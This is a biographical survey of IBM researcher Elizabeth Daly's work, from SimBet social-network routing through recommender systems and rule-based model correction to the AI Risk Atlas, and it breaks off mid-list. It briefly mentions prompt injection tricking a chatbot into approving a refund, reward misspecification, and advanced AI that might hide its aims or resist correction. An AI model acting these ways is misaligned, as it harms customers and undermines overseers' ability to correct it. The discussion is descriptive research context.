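# Elizabeth Daly: from network routing at Trinity College Dublin to trustworthy AI at IBM Research

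## Trinity College Dublin and the social-network routing paper, 2001–2009

Elizabeth M. Daly is a computer scientist at IBM Research in Dublin, where she leads the Interactive AI team. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers to which she belongs, lists her title as Senior Technical Staff Member in its profile *Spotlight on Elizabeth Daly* (2026). As a doctoral student at Trinity College Dublin, she studied how to route messages through networks of the devices people carry. At IBM she turned to recommender systems, software that selects items, people or actions likely to suit a user. From about 2020 she worked mainly on interactive AI, in which users can see the reasons for a decision and change how the system makes later ones. Her most recent work is in trustworthy AI, a term IBM and others use for efforts to make AI systems fair, explainable, reliable, safe and accountable.

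Daly took all her degrees at Trinity: a BA BAI in computer engineering in 2001, an MSc in networks and distributed systems in 2002 and a PhD in 2007. Her doctoral supervisor was Mads Haahr, a lecturer there who also built the random-number service RANDOM.ORG. Trinity's library catalogues the 186-page thesis as Daly's *Parasitic routing* (2007). The same year, she and Haahr presented *Social Network Analysis for Routing in Disconnected Delay-Tolerant MANETs* (2007) at MobiHoc, a conference on mobile networks. Her later biography on a conference's *keynote speakers* page gives that paper's title as the title of her thesis. An extended journal version of the paper, *Social Network Analysis for Information Flow in Disconnected Delay-Tolerant MANETs*, followed in 2009. Its author note includes the dates of her degrees. By then she was working on IBM's Lotus Connections team in Dublin.

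The two had written together before. dblp's *Elizabeth Daly*, a publication list, includes a 2005 paper by Daly, Alan Gray and Haahr on peer-to-peer networks that organise themselves around profiles of their members. (Two papers on image coding from 1988 and 1989 on the same page appear to be a namesake's.)

### Sending a message when no path exists

A mobile ad hoc network (MANET) is a set of wireless devices that move about freely and pass messages among themselves. The usual routing protocols for such networks need a chain of devices linking sender to receiver at the moment of sending. They fail without one, and a complete chain rarely exists where devices are few and seldom meet. In a delay-tolerant network, devices store messages and carry them until they meet another device. For example, a phone might receive a message in an office, be carried across town and pass the message on hours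 later.

The difficulty is choosing the carrier. Some earlier schemes controlled how devices moved, sending "message ferries" to collect and deliver data, and others depended on advance knowledge of when devices would meet. Daly and Haahr compared their method with two others that, like theirs, required neither this control nor this knowledge.

In Epidemic Routing, two devices that come into range compare lists of the messages they hold, and each copies those it lacks. If any route to the receiver exists, a copy will reach the receiver by the quickest one. The method therefore achieves the best possible delivery rate and delay, which researchers can use as a benchmark for methods that need fewer resources. Its copies flood the network and use up battery and storage.

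In PRoPHET, each device uses past encounters to estimate its chance of meeting every other device. The estimate rises each time the two devices meet and decays as time passes. If A often meets B, and B often meets C, A's estimate for C also rises. A device passes a message to another device if that device has a better chance of reaching the message's destination.

Daly and Haahr objected that methods of this kind can fail when the sender belongs to a tight group in which nobody has met the receiver, or met anybody who has. Every estimate is then zero, so there is no basis for choosing between them. Yet a route may exist through a member who knows someone in another group. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had argued in 1973 that such weak ties carry information between groups that would otherwise stay apart. Daly and Haahr set out to find the people, or phones, that act as bridges between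 groups.

They had some reason to expect bridges to exist and chains to be short. In Stanley Milgram's 1967 experiment, 60 people in Nebraska tried to get letters to a stockbroker in Boston, passing them only to someone they knew by first name. The median chain had about six intermediaries. Hsu and Helmy had also analysed records from university wireless networks and found that encounters between devices form a "small world" graph, in which short chains of contacts connect most members. Milgram's participants each picked a promising next person using only what they knew themselves, which mattered as much for routing as the short chains.

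### How SimBet works

The method, SimBet, passes a message to the device with the higher combined score for betweenness and similarity. Betweenness measures how much a person or device links others who are not directly linked. Similarity is the number of contacts a device shares with the message's destination. Betweenness helps a message leave its own group, and similarity guides it once it is near its destination.

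The sociologist Linton Freeman defined the standard form of betweenness. For each pair of other devices, it takes the fraction of the shortest paths between them that run through a given device. The device's betweenness is the sum of these fractions over all pairs. Calculating it requires a map of the entire network, which no phone has. Daly and Haahr therefore used a local version based only on a device's "ego network", which consists of the device, the devices it has met, and the links among them.

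To support using local betweenness in place of global betweenness, Daly and Haahr cited the sociologist Peter Marsden, who found that the two correlate well across a range of sample networks. They wrote that both measures gave the same ranking of members in one of these networks, the 14-person Bank Wiring Room, but the values they printed show a slight difference. Member w5 has the highest global betweenness (30, against 28.33 for w7), while w7 has the highest local betweenness (4.33, against 4 for w5). A device choosing on local betweenness alone would therefore sometimes keep a message it should pass on.

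When two devices meet, they go through the following steps:

1. Each delivers any messages addressed to the other.
2. They exchange lists of all the devices they have met.
3. Each updates its own betweenness and its similarity to possible destinations.
4. They exchange lists of the destinations for which they are carrying messages, with their betweenness and similarity values.
5. For each destination, the device with the higher combined score requests the messages. The other sends them and removes them from its queue, so only one copy of a message ever exists.

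The paper has a worked example of the third step for w8, a member of the Bank Wiring Room who has met w6, w7, w9 and s4. Among these four, only the pair w6 and s4 has no direct link. Three two-step paths join them, one each through w7, w8 and w9, so w8's betweenness is 1/3, or 0.33. A device can do this calculation with a small matrix A that has a 1 wherever two devices have met and a 0 elsewhere. Each entry of A² is the number of two-step paths between two devices. The device adds up the reciprocals of the entries for pairs with no direct link, counting each pair once.

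The same matrix also gives similarity. w8 shares two contacts with w6 (w7 and w9), three with w7, three with w9 and two with s4. Because nodes exchange contact lists, w8 can also calculate its similarity to nodes it has never encountered. It has never encountered w5, for example, but w7's list shows that w7 has. w8 therefore shares one contact with w5 and has a similarity of 1, which is enough to compare itself with other possible carriers.

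Betweenness and similarity have different scales, so SimBet turns each into a share before adding them. For device n meeting device m, with a message for destination d:

- similarity utility of n = Sim(n,d) / (Sim(n,d) + Sim(m,d))
- betweenness utility of n = Bet(n) / (Bet(n) + Bet(m))
- SimBet utility of n = α × similarity utility + β × betweenness utility, where α + β = 1

If a carrier with similarity 1 and betweenness 3 meets a device with similarity 4 and betweenness 2, the carrier's shares are 1/5 and 3/5, and the other device's are 4/5 and 2/5. With equal weights, the carrier scores 0.4 and the other device 0.6, so the carrier hands over the message even though the other device is less central. With β, the weight on betweenness, at 0.9, the carrier would keep the message, by 0.56 to 0.44. Daly and Haahr used equal weights in their tests.

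### The test on the MIT phones

Daly and Haahr evaluated SimBet by simulation, using records from MIT's Reality Mining project, in which 100 people carried Nokia 6600 phones for nine months while software logged nearby Bluetooth devices. Daly and Haahr treated each sighting as a meeting at which the phones could exchange data. In the simulation, every device sent one message to every other device.

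| | Epidemic Routing | SimBet | PRoPHET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 9,116 | 9,022 | 8,948 |
| Average hops per message | 3.7 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Average delay | lowest | 40% longer than Epidemic | 60% longer than Epidemic |
| Total forwards | 33 times SimBet's | 12,739 | 16,519 |

The three methods deliver nearly the same number of messages. SimBet delivers 74 more than PRoPHET, a difference of less than 1%, and about 1% fewer than Epidemic Routing. Its advantage in this experiment is that it needs only a small fraction of the transmissions Epidemic Routing uses to flood the network, and its paths are less than half as long as PRoPHET's. However, the forward totals are hard to reconcile with the hop counts. At 4.5 hops each, 9,022 messages would need some 40,000 hand-overs, about three times the total in the paper. The two rows must count different things, and the hop figures are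 probably more reliable for comparing SimBet with PRoPHET.

In a second experiment, Daly and Haahr tested the case that had motivated the method by restricting senders and receivers to the least connected devices, beginning with the bottom two and adding two more at a time. PRoPHET did badly, and SimBet beat it by as much as 50 percentage points among the bottom two devices and by 25 points among the bottom six. SimBet's large gain came in this experiment, as one would expect if it does move messages from isolated devices to central ones. However, these percentages are based on very few messages. Two devices that send each other one message produce two messages, so a gap of 50 points is a single message. Six devices produce 30, so 25 points is seven or eight messages.

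Daly and Haahr also used the trace to check the local betweenness measure on real contacts, where it correlated with the global measure at 0.971. Two phones were far more central than the rest, which matched the MIT team's interviews about friendship, which had revealed two cliques linked by two people. SimBet exploits this structure, but results from one university's phones cannot establish how common it is elsewhere. The simulation also assumed, optimistically, that every contact lasted long enough for a full transfer of contact lists and messages, whereas two phones that pass in a corridor may have only seconds.

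### Tie strength and message copies

The 2009 article addressed two weaknesses of betweenness. A central device attracts traffic and may become congested, and a link to it may be unavailable when a message has to be sent. Daly and Haahr therefore added a third quantity, tie strength, and named the extended method SimBetTS.

Tie strength is the sum of three ratios, which measure how often a device has met the destination, how long they have spent in contact and how recently they last met. Each ratio divides the evidence for a strong tie by the evidence against it. If 20 of a device's 100 encounters were with the destination, for example, the frequency ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. When two devices meet, SimBetTS converts tie strength into a share, as SimBet did with the other two quantities, and sums all three shares with equal weight.

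The new version could also copy messages. Each message starts with an allowance of copies, set to four in the tests. When a carrier meets a better-placed device, it gives that device a copy and splits the allowance in proportion to their scores, so the better-placed device can make more of the remaining copies. With an allowance of one, the method uses a single copy, as before.

Daly and Haahr used three more Bluetooth traces for the tests, all from the Haggle project run by Cambridge University and Intel Research. The first followed eight researchers and interns at Intel for three days, the second followed 12 people at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory for five days, and the third followed a group of attendees at the INFOCOM 2005 conference for three days. The networks had 128, 223 and 264 devices respectively, including outside devices that participants came near.

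When the simulation used one measure at a time, betweenness delivered the most messages, but it relied on very few devices. In the conference trace a single device made as much as 65% of all deliveries, and in the Intel trace one device made more than half. Combining the measures cut the conference figure to under 30% and delivered more messages overall. At Cambridge it spread the load less, because most routes led through one person's device anyway. The more even load is perhaps the article's most useful result for anyone building such a system. The simulation still assumed that devices could exchange everything at every encounter, so an overloaded device suffered no penalty, whereas a real phone would run down its battery relaying other people's messages.

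SimBetTS beat PRoPHET by far more than SimBet had in 2007. On the Cambridge trace, it improved delivery by 100% with single copies and by 300% when both methods could make copies. The short traces may explain some of this, since even a slow method has time to deliver nearly everything over nine months. With copies, SimBetTS came close to Epidemic Routing's delivery on the conference trace but was clearly behind on the Intel trace, so the results were less even than Daly and Haahr's conclusion that delivery was comparable. SimBetTS still needed about 98% fewer forwards than Epidemic Routing on the Intel trace.

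### Successors and critics

Daly and Haahr believed in 2007 that they were the first to apply social network analysis to routing in this way. *SimBetAge* (Bitsch Link, Viol and colleagues, 2009) placed them among the first to bring it to delay-tolerant networks. By 2011 there was enough such work for *Beyond Traditional DTN Routing* (Schurgot, Comaniciu and Jaffrès-Runser) to survey a trend toward social-based protocols.

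One of the earliest was *BUBBLE Rap*, which Hui, Crowcroft and Yoneki of Cambridge presented at MobiHoc in 2008. They likened their use of betweenness to SimBet's, but replaced similarity with explicit communities. A message passes to increasingly popular devices until it reaches a member of the destination's community, then to devices that are increasingly popular within that community. On the MIT data, this delivered about as many messages as PRoPHET with half the transmissions.

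The main criticism of SimBet was that its matrix records only whether two devices have ever met, so a chance encounter months ago counts as much as daily contact. Bitsch Link and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University, instead gave each link a freshness between 0 and 1, which decays exponentially while two devices are apart and grows when they meet. They also added a version of betweenness that considers only paths leading toward the destination. On the second half of the MIT trace, which holds about 96% of its contacts, their best variants delivered 95% more than SimBet but only about 6% more than PRoPHET. The original SimBet therefore made little more than half as many deliveries as PRoPHET, whereas Daly and Haahr had found it slightly ahead on data from the same phones. The set-ups differ, so this does not directly refute the 2007 result, but it does suggest that SimBet's small overall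 lead was fragile.

In *Know Thy Neighbor*, Hossmann, Spyropoulos and Legendre of ETH Zurich explained why a permanent memory of contacts does harm. They used a trace of 20 people in one laboratory as an example. After two hours, the contact graph showed clear differences between devices. After 72 hours, everybody had met everybody and all devices had the same betweenness and similarity, so SimBet could not distinguish between them. When the researchers varied how many links the graph kept, SimBet did best within a fairly narrow range. With a nearly empty or nearly complete graph, it did no better than waiting to meet the receiver. On the MIT data, the best setting kept under a tenth of all possible links and roughly doubled deliveries compared with waiting.

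Hossmann and colleagues' remedy kept SimBet's formulas but had each device remember only its most recent or most frequent contacts. The device adjusts the number of contacts it keeps until its similarity values separate into two clear groups, one for regular acquaintances and one for chance ones. This recovered most of the best performance without prior knowledge of the network. They concluded that the choice of contacts to remember matters more than the choice of social measure, which applied to BUBBLE Rap as much as to SimBet.

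Daly and Haahr published one more article on the subject in 2010, *The challenges of disconnected delay-tolerant MANETs*. Daly had already begun applying the measures to other kinds of network. In 2009 she published a paper of her own on what localised centrality can reveal about collaborative networks, where the links connect people who work together rather than phones that pass each other.

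## Recommender systems at IBM, from Cambridge to Dublin, 2007–2019

Daly's first known post at IBM was in product development, on the team for Lotus Connections, the company's social networking software for businesses. According to the biography in Daly and Haahr's 2009 article, she worked at the IBM Dublin Software Laboratory and was a part-time lecturer at Trinity. She then became a postdoctoral researcher at IBM's Center for Social Software in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before returning to Ireland to join IBM Research in Dublin.

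The exact dates of these moves are unclear. According to dblp, her earliest papers with Werner Geyer and David Millen, the IBM researchers who were her main co-authors in Cambridge, date from 2010. She had moved to the Dublin research laboratory by 13 February 2012, when a call for demonstrations at the RecSys 2012 conference on recommender systems listed her affiliation as IBM Research, Ireland (Church, 2012). The Cambridge post therefore fell somewhere between 2009 and early 2012.

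### How suggested contacts change a network

Social network sites suggest people a user might know or want to meet. Researchers mostly judged these suggestions by accuracy, meaning how often users accepted them or how well they predicted existing links. But each accepted suggestion adds a link, so the recommender gradually changes the network it bases later suggestions on.

Daly, Geyer and Millen studied this effect in *The Network Effects of Recommending Social Connections* (2010). In a large user study on SocialBlue, an IBM social network site, they compared the effects of four recommendation algorithms. They were among the first to examine how recommendations affect network structure, both across a whole network and around individual users.

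The choice of algorithm matters because different algorithms introduce different people. In 2009, Chen and colleagues had compared four ways of recommending people:

- **Friend-of-friend** counts the contacts that two users have in common.
- **Content matching** compares the words in two users' profiles, status messages, tags and other text.
- **Content plus link** combines this comparison with evidence of a short chain of connections or comments between the two users.
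- **SONAR** combines several kinds of evidence about people's relationships.

Friend-of-friend uses the same count as SimBet's similarity measure and has a similar weakness. It cannot recommend anyone to a user who shares no contacts with people outside their circle. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it could make recommendations for only 57.2% of users, compared with 87.7% for SONAR.

It can also reduce the importance of the people who connect others. In the Bank Wiring Room network, for example, a friend-of-friend recommender would probably suggest w6 and s4 to each other because they share three contacts. If they connected, w8's local betweenness would fall from 0.33 to 0, because all of w8's contacts would then be directly linked. Content matching could instead create a new bridge by introducing two people from separate groups who write about the same subject.

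*Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) reported that friend-of-friend suggestions can make the number of connections per person more equal at first, but substantially less equal in the long term. To see the initial effect, suppose one person knows five others, none of whom know each other. If the recommender suggests the five to one another and they all connect, everyone in the group has five contacts.

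The long-term effect is harder to detect because links made through recommendations also influence which connections people later make on their own. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* found that the effects could persist after the recommendations stopped. In its simulations, removing these indirect effects made the network move faster toward the form it would have had without a recommender. A study that measures a network soon after users accept suggestions could therefore get even the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

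Daly also worked on recommending things other than people. She and Geyer published a 2011 paper on using location and social information to narrow down which events to recommend. Another paper that year, with Michael Muller, Liang Gou and Millen, described "Social Lens", which filtered a company's message streams around collections that users defined themselves. Users thus had a direct part in personalisation well before Daly worked on recommenders that hold a dialogue.

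### Traffic and city services in Dublin

Daly worked on a different set of problems at the Dublin laboratory. Its founding director, Lisa Amini, led it from 2010 to 2013 and built its strategy around "smarter cities". According to MIT-IBM AI Lab's *Lisa Amini*, the strategy included energy, water management, transport and linked open data (public data published so that records in one dataset can refer to records in another).

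In 2013, Daly, Freddy Lécué and Veli Bicer published *Westland Row Why So Slow?*, whose title refers to a street in central Dublin. They combined social media with linked data to help people understand traffic conditions in real time. Speed measurements can show that a street is congested but not the cause, which a post about an accident or a listing for a nearby concert might explain.

In their 2015 paper *Crowd Sourcing, with a Few Answers*, Daly, Michele Berlingerio and François Schnitzler considered how to recommend which commuters to ask for traffic updates. The recommender selects people for a traffic manager, whereas most recommenders select items for a user. This is somewhat like choosing a message carrier in a delay-tolerant network, since both depend on finding a person who is likely to be in a useful place, but a commuter must also be willing to reply.

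Other projects from these years applied recommendation and search to decisions about city life. A 2014 system recommended housing based on the journeys a resident would need to make and other criteria. Daly also worked with Adi Botea and Akihiro Kishimoto on planning journeys when travel may not run exactly to timetable. A 2016 project recommended bundles of services for people's care plans.

### Recommenders that hold a dialogue

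In 2018, Daly, Öznur Alkan and Inge Vejsbjerg presented a recommender system for building sales teams. In 2019, she, Alkan and three other colleagues presented *Where Can My Career Take Me?*, a paper on using dialogue to recommend career goals.

Career recommendations show why a recommender might need dialogue. If someone ignores a suggestion to become a manager, the system cannot determine whether they dislike managing people, feel unready or do not want to move to another city. Each reason calls for a different next suggestion. If the user can state the reason, the system does not have to infer it from later choices.

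Daly and her colleagues also worked on IRF, a framework that lets users interact with recommenders through dialogue and is not tied to a single subject such as careers. They demonstrated it at the 2019 RecSys conference and published a full article on it in 2021. Bart Knijnenburg, who had studied how people experience recommender systems, joined them for the article.

Dialogue also makes a recommender harder to evaluate. Records of past choices can show whether a system would have predicted what a person chose, but not how that person would have answered a question or responded to an explanation. In 2019, Alkan, Daly and Botea proposed an evaluation framework for interactive recommenders. In 2021, Daricia Wilkinson, Daly and others published an article on how different styles of justification affected chatbot recommendations. By then Daly was also working on letting users correct machine-learning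 models with if-then rules.

### Awards and conference roles

Daly has twice won the Best Short Paper award at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. ACM RecSys' *RecSys Best Paper Awards* lists the 2010 paper on network effects, one of two winners that year, and the 2015 paper on asking commuters for traffic updates.

She also helped run the conference three times, as demo co-chair in Dublin in 2012, workshop co-chair in 2016 and program co-chair in 2020. *Thank You for Your Service!*, a 2026 analysis of RecSys chairs, found that 180 of the 289 people in its dataset had held only one such role. In 2018 she co-wrote a manifesto with 20 others on how to predict the performance of search, language and recommender systems. It came out of a workshop at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany.

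## Letting users correct AI models, 2020–2023

A machine-learning model learns from past decisions, so it can keep following a policy that has since changed. It can also miss a business rule that its data never reflected. The loan officer or policy specialist who notices the error usually cannot change the model. Someone has to relabel old cases or wait for new ones, then retrain the model, which can be slow and expensive.

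Suppose a lender approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree, and then lowers the age limit to 26. Although the lender can write the new policy in one line, a model trained on earlier decisions may still reject a 28-year-old who meets the other two conditions, because none of those decisions reflect the change.

Work on this problem is part of interactive machine learning. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview Daly wrote with three colleagues, defines the field as the design of algorithms and interfaces that engage users in building models. With IRF, she and Öznur Alkan had already let people adjust recommendations through dialogue. They and others at IBM now turned to feedback rules, if-then statements that users write to tell a model how to decide a class of cases.

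### Laying rules over a model

Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, described an "overlay" that changes a system's decisions without retraining its model. They had presented the work at AAAI, a general AI conference, in 2021. In the loan example, it works as follows:

1. An explainer algorithm summarises the model's behaviour as if-then rules. One of them approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree.
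2. The user changes 30 to 26. The overlay stores both versions of the rule, with a transformation for applicants who fall between them.
3. A 28-year-old applies. The model predicts rejection, but the new rule calls for approval.
4. The overlay changes the applicant's age to 31, just past the old limit, and runs the model again.
5. If the model now predicts approval, age was the obstacle, and the overlay approves the loan.

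If the model still predicts rejection, the cause may be something else, such as the applicant's debts. Under a "soft constraint", the overlay accepts this second prediction. Under a "hard constraint", it follows the user's rule regardless, which is useful when the rule is a legal requirement.

The second run is the main advantage over a simple filter, which would approve everyone who met the three conditions and ignore whatever else the model had learned about risky loans. However, the explainer's rules only approximate the model. If the model's predictions change at age 33, an age of 31 is not enough, and the soft version will wrongly reject the applicant.

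Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public datasets of 569 to 45,211 cases, covering tic-tac-toe, banknotes, breast cancer and a bank's marketing calls. Instead of recruiting human participants, they simulated the user with a set of rules learned from all the data, apparently including the test cases, so the simulated user had more information than a real one would. These rules were 90.3% accurate on the marketing data and at least 97.6% accurate on the others.

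The model was first trained on a fifth of the data, then retrained on more in stages. Between retrainings, soft constraints improved its accuracy and usually did better than hard ones. Tic-tac-toe was the exception, as might be expected, since fixed rules decide the game.

In another test, the model started with only 2% of the data. Daly and colleagues compared the overlay with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the most informative cases for a person to label and the model then retrains. Active learning soon overtook soft constraints but fell behind hard ones. A rule seems to help a model more than a label does, although the rules in this test came from a source that had access to all the data.

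### Retraining on synthetic cases

Patches accumulate, and a system with many of them becomes hard to maintain. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, put the feedback into the model itself. Daly was again a co-author. FROTE (Feedback Rule-Based Oversampling Technique) creates synthetic training cases that obey the rules and retrains the model on them:

1. If the user permits, it first relabels or removes old cases that contradict the new rules.
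2. It selects existing cases that a rule covers. If there are fewer than six, it drops conditions from the rule until it finds enough similar cases.
3. It combines each selected case with one of its five nearest neighbours. From applicants aged 27 and 29 who earn 55,000 and 65,000, it might create one aged 28 who earns 60,000. The synthetic case must satisfy the full rule, which also supplies its label, "approve".
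4. It retrains the model and keeps the new batch only if the model's score improves.
5. It repeats this up to a limit, which was 200 rounds in the tests.

The score rewards obedience to the rules without ignoring everybody else:

- score = (share of cases the rules cover × agreement with the rules) + (share they do not cover × F1)

F1 is a standard measure of a classifier's performance, with a maximum of 1. Suppose the rules cover 10% of cases. If agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while F1 elsewhere falls from 0.80 to 0.79, the score rises by 0.040 − 0.009, or 0.031. A small change in the score can therefore hide a large change for the people a rule concerns. (During training, FROTE gives the two parts equal weight because it cannot know how many future cases the rules will cover.)

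Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight public datasets with three types of model. They made feedback rules by randomly altering rules that described the original models. Adding synthetic cases improved the score more than relabelling alone did, especially when the training data had no cases covered by the new rule. The gains varied widely. With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, agreement with the rules on wine-quality data rose by 0.354 on average, and F1 on cases outside the rules fell by 0.023. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the average change in score on breast cancer data was 0.000.

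They also compared FROTE with the overlay on three datasets. These are the average changes in score for random forests:

| Dataset | Overlay, soft | Overlay, hard | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Mushroom | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| Adult (census incomes) | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |

FROTE had the best average in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was random forests on the Adult data, where the soft overlay gained about three times as much. Hard constraints did badly mainly on cases outside the new rules. One likely reason is that the overlay reverses the decision for anyone who met the old rule but not the new one, even if the model based that decision on other factors.

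The altered rules often differed sharply from what the models had learned, which favours retraining. The overlay works better for a small, urgent change, such as moving an age limit the same day, or when nobody can retrain the model. FROTE suits larger or more numerous changes, provided the user has the training data and can retrain the model repeatedly. Alkan and colleagues suggested using both, with the overlay as a short-term patch until the model can be changed.

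### Conflicting rules and mistaken users

Two rules conflict if they give different answers for the same case. One manager might approve everyone who meets the new loan conditions, while another rejects everyone who has been in their job for less than a year. A 28-year-old with a master's degree, a good salary and a new job falls under both rules.

Daly and colleagues kept such conflicts out of their overlay tests. Alkan and colleagues offered three ways to resolve them before FROTE runs. The user can exclude the overlap from both rules, give it a mixture of the two labels, or ask the experts to agree. A mixture is easy to compute but awkward for a lender, because the model then learns from near-identical applicants with opposite outcomes. Getting the managers to agree takes longer but settles the policy.

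A rule can also be wrong. To test the effect of this, Alkan and colleagues gave FROTE a rule that did not hold in the test data and varied the share of synthetic cases that had to follow it. On mushroom data, agreement with the true labels in the affected region rose by 0.249 when the share was 80%, but by 0.173 when it was 100%. Enforcing the rule less strictly therefore helped, although the benefit was less clear in the overall score and the user still has to know when to doubt a rule.

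Evidence from real users is less encouraging than these simulations. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) combined experiments on people with simulations of a task in which users chose the features a model should use to classify the sentiment of text. On average, their changes did not improve the model and may have made it worse at handling new cases. Choosing features is different from stating a known policy, but in both tasks users make changes that affect the whole model after seeing only a small part of it.

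### Studies with users

Daly's group built a tool, AIMEE (AI Model Explorer and Editor), to make the effects of an edit easier to see. The version demonstrated at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference let users edit rules, then relabelled data and added synthetic cases before retraining, much as FROTE does. It also compared the old and new models in readable form, so a user could check whether the 28-year-old would now get the loan and which other applicants' results had changed.

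David Piorkowski, Daly and three others evaluated the tool in *AIMEE* (2023), which reports two user studies, with 23 participants in total, on using rules to understand and edit models. Participants interpreted the rules correctly and described where rules helped and where they did not, including in work with colleagues. One expected benefit was that developers could change a model without editing individual rows of data.

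The studies were small and exploratory, and they concerned AI developers, so they provide little evidence on whether a loan officer with no training in machine learning could correct a model safely.

*Building Trust in Interactive Machine Learning via User Contributed Interpretable Rules*, a 2022 paper by Lijie Guo, Daly, Bart Knijnenburg and three others, examines whether contributing rules makes people trust a model more. A loan officer, for example, may trust a model more after correcting it, or less after seeing how often it needs correcting. Greater trust is an improvement only if the corrected model is reliable.

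### Side effects of a correction

A correction can change decisions that nobody meant to change. If retraining makes age matter less in general, the model might also approve 28-year-olds without a master's degree. FROTE measures performance on cases the rules don't cover, but only as an average, which might barely change even if the model performed much worse for a small group.

*Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation* (2023), which Daly co-wrote with Nizhnichenkov, Nair and others, examined this problem in bias mitigation, a different kind of correction that alters a model's data, training or predictions to make outcomes fairer between groups. The researchers applied seven mitigation methods to data on job applications, incomes and bank marketing, then trained a decision tree to describe the people who lost out. They presented the results at a NeurIPS workshop on fairness.

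After mitigation, between 5.7% and 21.1% of people had an unfavourable prediction despite a favourable true outcome. The researchers concluded that, with every method, some people were harmed solely because of the mitigation. Their analysis cannot establish this, because it compared the new predictions with the true outcomes rather than with the original model's predictions. On the marketing data, the original model was already wrong in 10% of cases. One method left accuracy almost unchanged and put 8.0% of people in the "negatively impacted" group, but the original model's predictions were probably wrong for many of them too.

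The decision tree was also poor at identifying the negatively affected group. In its best result, only 33.9% of the people it flagged belonged to that group. One of its rules picked out men with good grades who spoke no foreign languages, did not swim and had not applied to a particular company, which looks more like a chance pattern than an explanation.

Later work is better evidence for the general concern. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that mitigation substantially reduced the privileged group's rate of favourable decisions in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, and substantially raised the unprivileged group's rate in 37.5% to 84.4%. These methods therefore narrow the gap partly by giving the privileged group fewer favourable decisions.

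The rule-based methods do not apply directly to language models, because a feedback rule needs named columns such as age and income. Alkan and colleagues acknowledged that FROTE may work only on tabular data. Developers usually correct language models with written instructions or further training, and Daly later worked on AI Steerability 360, a toolkit for steering them.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that techniques aimed at racial bias lowered a score of the models' overall quality by an average of 1.70 points on race and 3.20 points on professions, which the techniques did not target. Nizhnichenkov (2026) later published a dataset for studying gender bias inside language models, as part of a master's thesis.

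### Agreeing on the objective

Daly brought this work together in a 2023 keynote, *Let's Agree to Agree*. She argued that AI systems are good at achieving the objectives they are given, but that it is harder to ensure that the user and the system share the same objective. Users therefore need to understand a system's decisions and be able to correct them. The open problems she listed included the knock-on effects of feedback and the balance between automation and human intervention.

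Daly called this "alignment", a word researchers also use for preventing advanced AI from pursuing its own goals. The loan model has no such goals. It reproduces old decisions and does not resist an edited rule. Research on advanced AI must also consider systems that might hide their aims or resist correction. Explanations from such systems would be a poor basis for editing them.

In 2023 Daly co-wrote a paper with Jasmina Gajcin and others on using human feedback to correct a badly specified reward, the score that some AI systems learn to maximise. A system can earn a high score from such a reward without doing what its designers wanted.

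Agreement between a system and its user also leaves out the people the decisions affect. A lender could write a feedback rule that unfairly excludes older applicants, and either method would try to apply it. Alkan and colleagues acknowledged that feedback could introduce bias, deliberately or by accident. They argued that auditors can inspect a written rule, whereas the reasoning behind thousands of relabelled cases is much harder to recover.

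## Tools for AI risk and her current role, 2024–2026

Daly's group began building tools to work out which language model failures matter for a particular use and how to test for them. A lender can list a loan model's possible mistakes in advance because the model gives one of two answers, but a language model can produce almost any text. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might invent a refund policy, insult a customer or repeat someone's personal details.

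Which risks to check for depends on what the model is used for. In *Usage Governance Advisor*, Daly, Rooney and colleagues (2024) gave the example of toxic language. Checking for it would be excessive if a model only extracts names and other details from documents, but it is important if the model writes text for people to read.

Developers also had too many lists of risks to choose from. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at MIT collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Different lists often give the same harm different names and boundaries. IBM calls false output "hallucination", while NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "confabulation". OWASP, a software security community, listed a related risk, "overreliance", which is when people trust the output too much. A company that has tested for one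 of these has not necessarily covered the others.

### The AI Risk Atlas

The AI Risk Atlas, IBM's catalogue of the risks of AI systems, grew out of a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board. IBM Research already had toolkits for measuring problems such as unfairness in older kinds of model, but people were finding new risks in generative AI faster than researchers could measure them. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue and the tools around it. Daly is one of the paper's 20 authors, listed alphabetically.

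The catalogue groups risks by where they originate. These are examples of how each category might apply to a customer-service chatbot:

| Category | Entry in the Atlas | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Personal information in data | The training data includes customers' addresses |
| Inference | Prompt injection attack | A customer's message contains instructions that trick the chatbot into approving a refund |
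| Output | Hallucination | The chatbot invents a refund policy |
| Non-technical | Incomplete usage definition | Nobody has decided whether the chatbot may promise refunds |

Each entry in the Atlas describes a risk and explains why it is a concern, with a public example where one exists. A label shows whether the risk is traditional, amplified by generative AI or specific to it. Personal information in training data is a traditional risk, for instance, while prompt injection is specific to generative AI. By October 2026 the Atlas also had a category for agentic risks, which come from AI systems that take actions as well as producing text.

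The 2025 version had some of the problems it was meant to solve. "Lack of training data transparency" and "Lack of data transparency" were separate entries in different categories, although both concerned poor documentation of training data. The entry for "extraction attack" began by defining a different attack, attribute inference, so someone who relied on that definition could choose the wrong test.

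### From a described use to tests and safeguards

Risk Atlas Nexus, which IBM now calls AI Atlas Nexus, is open tooling that links the Atlas to other risk lists, tests and mitigations. Its users start by describing what they want an AI system to do. In one of IBM's examples, a system helps customer-support agents by generating responses, recommendations and summaries of claims. The tools can take this description through the following steps:

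1. A language model identifies the system's domain, purpose and capabilities, who will use it and whom it will affect.
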